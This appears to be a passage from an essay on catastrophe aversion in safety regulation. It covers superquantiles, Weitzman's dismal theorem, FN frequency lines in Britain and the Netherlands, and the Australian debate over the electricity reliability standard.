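These rules can also violate the Pareto principle by favouring an option that is worse for everyone. If a weighted coin in situation A gave Ann and Bob a 52% chance of both living, Bommier and Zuber's rule with ε at 0.2 would score A at 0.94, below the score of 1 for B, where each has only a 50% chance. A regulator who followed the rule would have to tell both people that she had lowered their chances of survival to rule out their dying together.

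### Which way fairness points

Fairness gives no good independent reason for catastrophe aversion. If fairness means equal chances, it gives no reason to prefer A or B, since Ann and Bob each have a 1 in 2 chance of dying in both. B also has the smallest possible spread in the number of deaths, so equal chances are compatible with avoiding catastrophes. Lichtenstein and colleagues claimed in 1990 that one can achieve only one of three goals: minimising deaths, sharing risk equally and avoiding catastrophes. That claim is too strong when risks depend on one another. The skipper who draws lots shares risk equally and avoids a catastrophe, with no more expected deaths than if he had let everyone aboard.

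If fairness means that people should end up equally well off, it counts against catastrophe aversion, because B always leaves one person alive and the other dead. Equality of outcomes seems a poor guide to large disasters. Under Fleurbaey's rule with the square root, a 26% chance that a whole country survives and a 74% chance that everyone in it dies is better than the certain survival of half the population. A less curved function would give a less extreme answer, but an option with more expected deaths would still sometimes rank higher because more people would share the same fate.

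Some complaints about fairness look like catastrophe aversion because large accidents often kill people who live close together. The neighbours of a chemical plant may object to being put in danger for the benefit of customers elsewhere. They would have the same complaint if the plant killed one of them every year instead of a hundred once a century, but an aversion factor would treat the two cases differently. Paying the neighbours or moving the plant would answer the complaint.

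Gajdos and colleagues also mention that a society may want to spread risks across families and neighbourhoods. A flood that kills 50 people in one village may be less fair than one that kills five in each of ten villages, and will probably do more lasting harm to the village. The power model gives both floods the same score because each kills 50 people.

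## Consequences nobody has traced, and safety margins in regulation

No analysis of an accident's consequences is complete. A regulator might want a safety margin against large accidents even if she sees nothing unfair in them and does not dislike risk for its own sake. Her analysts may have missed some consequences, and those may grow with the size of the accident.

An assessment can have three kinds of gap. The analyst may know of a consequence but have no data on it, she may be unable to settle on its probability, or nobody may have thought of the consequence.

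Missing data is the easiest gap to deal with. Suppose an analyst knows that a fire at a plant would drive away customers, but has no record of how many. If she leaves the loss out, she in effect enters zero, which she knows is wrong. Even a rough average will usually be closer, and it is a better remedy than a general aversion factor, which would also raise the weight of accidents that drive nobody away.

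Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Engineering Decisions Under Risk-Averseness*, mention an "inability or unwillingness to model certain consequences" as one reason a decision-maker might be risk averse. They don't say when engineers should be averse, but they warn against using aversion as a substitute for modelling the consequences properly. They think the analyst should model the consequences as far as she can before choosing her attitude to risk.

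Probabilities can be harder to estimate than costs. Van Caelenberg, O'Malley and colleagues (2024) write that planners of electricity grids now face many sources of "deep uncertainty", meaning that nobody can defend a particular probability distribution. A planner may be able to describe a severe shortage and estimate its cost, but have no good reason to call it a 1 in 100 event rather than a 1 in 1,000 one.

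Analysts cannot estimate the size or probability of a consequence that nobody has imagined. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 led to restrictions on the sale of sheep from Welsh hills, which lasted until 2012. Hardly anyone assessing a Soviet reactor before the accident would have listed such restrictions as a possible consequence.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

One way to allow for doubtful probabilities is to use a superquantile, the average loss over some worst share of the possible outcomes. In finance it is called conditional value-at-risk. Suppose an analyst's best estimates for a plant are as follows.

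| Loss in a year ($ million) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 2% |

The expected loss is 0.8 + 2, or $2.8 million. The worst 5% of outcomes are the 2% chance of losing $100 million and 3% from the chance of losing $10 million. The average loss across them is (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10)/0.05, or $46 million. A regulator who uses this figure is far more cautious than one who uses the expected loss.

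Rockafellar and Royset show that she need not be averse to risk. The superquantile is also the expected loss that a risk-neutral person would calculate if she allowed each of her probabilities to be several times too low and assumed the least favourable combination. For the worst 5%, each probability can be up to 20 times too low. The 2% chance of losing 100 then becomes 40%, the other 60% goes to the loss of 10, and the average is again 46.

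| Share of outcomes averaged | Superquantile ($ million) | Each probability may be too low by a factor of up to |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.8 | 1 |
| Worst 50% | 5.6 | 2 |
| Worst 20% | 14 | 5 |
| Worst 5% | 46 | 20 |
| Worst 1% | 100 | 100 |

This is an advantage over an exponent, because evidence can inform the choice. If good failure records suggest that the estimates are wrong by at most a factor of two, the regulator has no reason to go beyond $5.6 million, and her margin should shrink as the records improve. With an exponent of 1.2, the margin would stay the same however much she learned.

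But the superquantile doesn't always express catastrophe aversion. For a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10 and a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is 10 and 20 respectively, but over the worst 20% it is 5 for both.

It also doesn't help with consequences that nobody has imagined. If the plant could cause a $1 billion loss that is missing from the table, the worst 5% still average $46 million, because the missing loss has no probability in the table to scale up.

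Simpler formulas, such as adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected loss, can rank a worse plan above a better one. Suppose one plan loses either 0 or 2, with equal chances, and a second loses 1 when the first loses 0 and 2 when the first loses 2. The second plan never loses less than the first and sometimes loses more. But with a multiple of two, the first plan scores 1 + 2 = 3 and the second scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the formula ranks the second as better. Rockafellar and Royset use an equivalent example against such formulas.

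### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Doubt about probabilities matters most for extreme losses. Suppose losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a loss more than 6 above the average is then about one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation is really 3, the chance of such a loss rises to about 1 in 4,400, which is more than 200,000 times as high.

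The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) built his "dismal theorem" on this effect, with climate change in mind. Because people have limited data, they can't rule out a very wide spread of outcomes, so the probability of ever worse outcomes falls slowly, which economists call a fat tail. Weitzman combined the fat tail with a common utility function under which misery grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

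Suppose the badness of an outcome is 1 divided by the share of present consumption that remains, so that keeping a tenth scores 10 and keeping a hundredth scores 100. Suppose also that the first outcome has a probability of 1 in 100, the second 1 in 1,000, and so on. Each step makes the outcome ten times as bad and a tenth as likely, so each outcome adds 0.1 to the expected badness, and the sum grows without limit. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger slightly.

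William Nordhaus replied that this happens only under special conditions. If each outcome in the series were a hundredth as likely as the one before, the sum would be about 0.11. If consumption could not fall below a thousandth of its present level, the sum would stop at 0.3. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if there is a limit on how much an extra dollar can be worth to a ruined society, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. Weitzman did not think spending should be unlimited either. He took the theorem as a warning that the answer may depend mostly on assumptions about outcomes nobody has observed. The criticism does not remove that problem, since lowering the minimum level of consumption from a thousandth to a millionth would double the sum to 0.6.

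According to Ericson and Kruse's *Preference Representations for Catastrophic Risk Analysis* (2013), if the harm from falling consumption can grow without limit, a "tyranny of catastrophic risks" follows, in which extremely unlikely disasters determine every decision. If the harm has a limit, expected utility theory ignores any disaster, however terrible, once its probability is low enough.

The theorem gives little support to aversion factors for industrial accidents. An accident at a plant with 20,000 people within reach of its gas can't kill 20 million, so the sum over outcomes ends early. Where the tail is fat, the large result comes from averaging an ordinary utility function over all outcomes, including the extreme ones. An analyst who cut off the tail and multiplied the rest by a factor would probably miss most of that result.

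### Chichilnisky's axioms for rare catastrophes

Graciela Chichilnisky regards the neglect of very unlikely disasters as a fault in the theory. *The topology of fear* (Chichilnisky, 2009) calls a way of ranking options insensitive to rare events if, whenever it ranks one option above another, changing what happens in sufficiently unlikely events could not reverse that order.

Expected utility theory has this property when utilities are bounded. Suppose badness runs from 0 to 100, and two options have an average badness of 10 and 11. Changing what happens in an event with a probability below 1 in 200 shifts each average by less than 0.5. The first option is therefore still better, even if the change gives it the worst possible outcome in that event.

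Chichilnisky traces the property to an axiom called monotone continuity and proposes three axioms in its place. These require the ranking to be linear and continuous, sensitive to rare events, and sensitive to frequent ones. The rules that satisfy them combine expected utility with a separate response to extreme events, and they agree with expected utility when there are no rare catastrophes.

The mathematics of that separate term is difficult, but a rough imitation shows why someone might hesitate to adopt it. Suppose a regulator scores each option by adding 99% of its average badness to 1% of its worst possible badness. Cutting the chance of a disaster with a badness of 100 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million lowers her score by about 0.1. Eliminating the remaining one-in-a-million chance lowers it by about 1. She would value the last step about ten times as much as the first, although the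 first prevents 999 times as many disasters. She would also have to know which disasters are possible, and it is easy to imagine more of them.

Chichilnisky argues in part that brain scans show unusual activity when people face events that frighten them, and that a theory of rationality should allow for such responses. These scans are better evidence of how people decide than of how they should decide. People also neglect small probabilities in some experiments and exaggerate them in others, so their reactions are an unreliable guide for regulators.

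### Losses that cannot be undone

Ericson and Kruse hold that a true catastrophe changes society irreversibly, which makes it more than a very large loss. Irreversibility can justify caution even without aversion to risk. In the 1970s Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own if people will learn more before they have to use it.

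Suppose draining a wetland would bring a town $30 million, and the wetland's flood protection is equally likely to be worth nothing or $50 million. Draining it now gains 30 − 25 = $5 million on average. If the town waits a year, at a cost of $2 million, a study will show which value is right. The town can then drain the wetland if the protection is worthless and keep it otherwise, for an average gain of 15 − 2 = $13 million. A risk-neutral town therefore waits, though someone who saw only the first calculation would think it timid.

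This argument also partly covers consequences that nobody has imagined. A town that still has its wetland can respond to a discovery without having predicted it.

But the argument depends on learning something during the wait. If nobody will know more in a year, waiting costs $2 million and brings no benefit. Spending can be irreversible too. A town that spends $30 million on a flood wall can't get the money back if the river turns out to be harmless, so the value of waiting may favour building the wall later. Irreversibility also doesn't distinguish large accidents from small ones in the way catastrophe aversion requires, because each death is permanent whether an accident kills one person or a hundred.

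### When ignorance cancels out

Unforeseen consequences may be good as well as bad. A derailment changes which passengers meet, whom they marry and which children they have, and one of those children may become a murderer or discover a vaccine. The philosopher James Lenman (2000) used such effects to argue that people have almost no idea which of their acts have the best consequences overall, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

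Hilary Greaves (2016) distinguished two versions of the problem of untraced consequences. When someone has no more reason to expect one act than another to lead to a murderer's birth, she can ignore that possibility, because the expected values cancel even though the actual effects don't. In harder cases there are definite reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. A reactor accident might set back a technology that would have prevented deaths from air pollution, or it might prompt reforms that prevent a worse accident. An analyst can't assume that two such effects are equal merely because she doesn't know which is larger.

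The balancing argument applies to the marriages and births after a derailment. It is less convincing for damage to things people have built to work, such as a power grid or a hospital, because there are many more ways to break them by accident than to improve them. An unforeseen effect of a large explosion is therefore more likely to be harmful than helpful. If such effects also grow faster than the direct loss, our ignorance of them is a reason for a safety margin against large accidents. If they don't, the margin should be the same percentage for accidents of every size and won't change any ranking.

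The regulator also has to consider what people would do instead because of the margin. When Germany closed its reactors, fossil fuels, which also harm people, replaced much of the electricity. A margin against one technology's unknown consequences may expose people to those of another. The case for a margin is strongest when the extra precaution is familiar and unlikely to have large side effects, such as a thicker wall or a greater distance from houses.

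### Limits on accident frequency

Regulators often express their attitude to large accidents through an FN line, a limit on how often accidents that kill *N* or more people may occur. The usual formula is

*F*(*N*) = *mN*^−*b*,

where *m* sets the general strictness and *b* sets how much stricter the limit becomes for larger accidents. On a chart whose axes both rise in powers of ten, the formula gives a straight line with a slope of −*b*. With *m* at 0.01, the line allows these frequencies:

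| Accident | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more deaths | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

An accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare when *b* is 1 and a hundred times as rare when *b* is 2. Plattner (2004), in *An integrative model of natural hazard risk evaluation*, therefore treats a slope of −1 as constant risk and a steeper slope as risk aversion. He adds that it is often unclear whether a regulator's line includes risk aversion, and how much.

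In the simplest case, where a hazard can cause accidents of only one size, their frequency times *N*^*b* must stay below *m*, so *b* plays the same role as the exponent α in the power model. A slope of −2 therefore implies the same follow-on losses as an α of 2. Few industrial accidents cause follow-on losses anywhere near that large.

Britain and the Netherlands chose different slopes for different reasons. In its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the British Health and Safety Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It based this point on the industrial complex at Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where it judged that society had been prepared to tolerate the risk. Analysts usually extend the point into a line with a slope of −1, which gives the *b* = 1 column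 of the table.

The Dutch guide value for hazardous installations was 0.001/*N*², or 1 in 100,000 years for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million years for 100. Dutch policymakers explained the square as an allowance for society's aversion to large accidents. The Dutch figure is 100 times stricter than the British one at 10 deaths and 1,000 times stricter at 100. But the British line marks what is intolerable, and companies must still reduce risks below it as far as is reasonably practicable. The Dutch value was a guide for planning decisions, and local authorities could exceed it if they gave reasons.

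Since January 2024, when a new environment and planning act took effect, Dutch rules have given a larger role to "attention areas" around hazardous sites, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could endanger people indoors. Authorities consider how design or distance could protect people there. This moves the rules away from a formula based on *N* and towards an analysis of what would happen in an accident.

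Switzerland has also used a slope of −2 in its criteria for major accidents. Plattner, who worked at the technical university in Zurich, wanted to replace that kind of aversion in assessments of natural hazards by counting indirect effects, such as the costs of new laws, recovery work and psychological support, together with the direct damage. He expected separate aversion terms to almost disappear from such a model. However, consequences would only partly replace aversion, because he also wanted to account for how voluntary, dreaded, familiar and reducible people consider a hazard.

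### How FN lines can reject the safer plant

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander (1997) showed that judging hazards against an FN line amounts to a minimax rule, which means choosing the option whose worst score is least bad. For each *N*, one can divide the frequency of accidents with at least *N* deaths by the frequency the line allows. Whether a plant passes depends only on the largest of these ratios, which must be 1 or less.

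Suppose the line is 0.01/*N*. One plant can have only accidents that kill exactly 10 people, at a rate of 1.1 in 1,000 years. It fails, although it kills an average of 0.011 people a year. A second plant can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, but passes because it sits 1% below the line throughout. It kills an average of about 0.074 people a year, nearly seven times as many, and its worst accident would kill a hundred times as many as any at the first plant. The power model ranks the first plant as safer for any exponent of 1 or more.

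The rule also gives odd results when the regulator is uncertain. Suppose one design would have an accident with 10 deaths 1.5 times in 1,000 years, and another would have an accident with 100 deaths 1.5 times in 10,000 years. Both exceed the limit by 50%. If a coin toss decides which one the company builds, accidents with 10 or more deaths have an average frequency of 0.825 in 1,000 years, and accidents with 100 deaths have an average frequency of 0.75 in 10,000 years, both within the limit. The regulator would reject either design but approve a coin toss between them, which violates the independence axiom. In practice, an analyst might not know which kind of accident a plant is prone to. The regulator would then approve the plant, but would reject it once a study established which kind it was, regardless of the answer.

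Evans and Verlander preferred to give each possible accident a disutility, a score for how bad it is, and to average the scores. Tim Bedford (2013) also studied utility functions as a basis for decisions about group risk, paying particular attention to uncertainty about the frequencies. Under such a rule, the coin toss always scores halfway between the two designs, so it can't be acceptable if neither design is. The regulator can still be averse to large accidents, but she has to state how much worse she thinks each size is. An FN line remains useful as a warning that something needs a closer look, and it is easier to explain to the public than an average of scores.

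### Rare, severe power cuts in Australia

Australian energy bodies have argued openly about whether the reliability standard for the electricity market in the eastern and southern states should include aversion to catastrophic risk. The standard limits expected unserved energy, which is the average amount of electricity that customers want but can't get because supply is short. The limit was 0.002% of demand in each region, or about ten minutes per customer a year.

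In 2018 the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) asked for permission to buy emergency reserves even when its forecasts met the standard. It simulated more than 20 million hours for the state of Victoria, and fewer than 0.03% had shortages. Shortages averaged 363 megawatts but exceeded 1,000 megawatts in 5% of the hours that had them. Events that large add little to the expected value because they are so unlikely.

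Brown, Lessem and colleagues (2019) summarise AEMO's objections to the standard in *High-Impact, Low-Probability Events and the Framework for Reliability*. AEMO argued that an average hides the shape and severity of the worst cases, that longer power cuts may do more harm per unit of electricity lost, and that the standard treats customers as risk neutral even though people buy insurance. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, had asked these consultants to examine the objections.

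Their main answer was that a severe shortage need not be severe for any one household, because the operator rotates the cuts. Suppose a million households each use one kilowatt, and the system is 10% short for ten hours. If the operator cuts off a different 100,000 households each hour, every household loses power for one hour. Ten one-hour shortages of the same size would have the same effect if each hit different households. Without rotation, 100,000 households would lose power for all ten hours, and the case for giving severe shortages extra weight would be stronger.

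The consultants concluded that the losses per customer were too small for the diminishing marginal value of money to justify any risk aversion. They said that customers might be loss averse, but knew of no survey on the question. Endgame Economics' *Advice on the form of the reliability standard* (2023), which an industry body submitted in a later review, reports that the consultants could find no evidence of risk aversion. That is accurate but easy to misread as a finding that customers are not risk averse, when the consultants also said that they did not know.

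Endgame Economics also cites survey values that fall as a power cut gets longer, contrary to AEMO's argument about long cuts. If each extra hour without power harms a household less than the hour before, a full account gives long cuts less weight per hour. Similarly, if the cost of a closed railway line doesn't depend on the number of deaths, it adds less per death when more people die.

Brown and colleagues also looked for precedents, and found no clear case of a government choosing a policy explicitly because of risk aversion. Yet the three American systems and one British system they studied aimed for more reliability than expected costs and benefits would justify, or bought more capacity than their standards required. In the PJM system in the eastern United States, for example, the arrangements implied about one shortage in 100 years, compared with a standard of one in ten years. Risk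 aversion was not the stated reason in any of the four. The consultants suggested that the models might miss some rare events, that the operators might want the same capacity for other kinds of emergency, or that institutions prefer too much reliability because customers pay for it. The first two explanations involve uncounted consequences or probabilities, and the third is the problem of officials protecting themselves.

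The Australian Energy Regulator took a position close to the view that a fuller analysis of consequences can replace aversion to catastrophic risk. Brown and colleagues report that its advice on transmission line investments recommended valuing rare, severe power cuts at a price that reflects how long they last and which customers they affect. The regulator worried that changing the probabilities instead would make the analysis less transparent.

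The argument returned as wind and solar power grew. AEMO (2023) proposed limiting the average outcome in years at or beyond the 1-in-10 level, a measure of tail risk that it compared to conditional value-at-risk. The AEMC Reliability Panel's *Review of the form of the reliability standard and administered price cap* (2024) considered this approach and several others but kept the expected value. Of the 12 organisations that commented on the draft, only AEMO opposed that decision.

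The panel had simulated a future grid under 94 years of weather and then resampled the results into 100,000 artificial years. It found that shortages would probably become longer and deeper but less frequent. None lasted more than a full day, and fewer than 2% led to more than one round of cuts for customers. The panel rejected inflating the probabilities of severe events because nobody could say which ones to inflate or by how much. It considered the superquantile hard to explain and less stable. The second objection makes sense because the worst 1% of 94 years is less than one year, so the result would depend on a single spell of bad weather.

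The panel also argued that events expected once in 100 years or more are too rare for any reliability standard, since equipment built for them might never run. This argument is weaker than the panel's other reason, that its simulations contained no events of that severity. Whether to prepare for a rare event depends on how much the event would cost as well as how often it is expected. Suppose a reserve costs $100 million a year and would prevent a cut that costs $20 billion once a century. The reserve saves $200 million a year on average, so it is worth buying even if it stands idle for decades.

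Resampling 94 years of weather, however, can't produce kinds of weather that those years didn't contain. The standard also leaves out network faults and cascading failures, which can black out a whole state for days. Brown and colleagues warned that cascading failures may be more likely while the operator is already cutting off customers, and that they could do far more harm per unit of lost electricity. They recommended addressing cascades directly, because the equipment that best prevents them may not be the best at preventing shortages. Giving more weight to rare shortages could easily lead the operator to buy the wrong equipment for preventing cascades.

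The panel had a further objection to a standard that AEMO favoured, with separate measures for the frequency, depth and duration of cuts. Customers might accept slightly longer cuts in exchange for far fewer of them, but separate limits don't allow that trade. Evans and Verlander found essentially the same fault in FN lines.

In April 2026 the AEMC Reliability Panel (2026) recommended relaxing the limit to 0.003% of demand, because meeting the stricter one would cost more than customers thought the extra reliability was worth. The AEMC said the change would raise the long-run average from about 10 minutes of cuts per customer a year to about 16. The proposed standard was still an expected value, with no extra weight for severe events.

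### Fitting a factor to the missing losses

A simple factor can be reasonable when an agency makes thousands of similar decisions and lacks the resources to analyze each one fully. The agency should fit the factor to past accidents of the same kind by comparing the total loss after each with the part it normally records. A factor fitted to accidents with up to 100 deaths provides little evidence about accidents with 10,000.

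The agency can treat unforeseen consequences in a similar way by comparing its old assessments with what happened. Suppose total losses were 1.3 times the forecast for small and large accidents alike. The agency should then raise all its estimates by 30%, which leaves its rankings unchanged. If the ratio was 1.1 for small accidents and 1.6 for large ones, the agency has grounds to give large accidents extra weight. It can use this weight without being averse to risk, and revise it as its forecasts improve. For accidents larger than any on record, the ratio is a guess, and the agency should say so.

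To avoid counting losses twice, the agency has to write down what its factor covers and lower the factor each time it starts to measure another consequence separately. Suppose accidents cause follow-on losses of 1.5 times the direct loss, with 0.9 from interrupted business and 0.6 from everything else. The right factor is 2.5, so an accident with a direct loss of 100 counts as 250. If the agency then starts to record interrupted business separately, the recorded loss rises to 190, and applying the old factor to it gives 475. The agency should instead multiply the direct loss by 1.6 and add the 90 for interrupted business, which still gives 250.

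Hidden margins are harder to remove. An engineer may triple her best estimate of an accident's probability to be safe, her manager may multiply the loss by 2.5, and the regulator may set a limit ten times stricter than it otherwise would. All three may be allowing for the same untraced consequences, but together they make the risk count 75 times as much. If the engineer and the manager pass on their best estimates, with a range, the regulator can add one margin and say what it is for.
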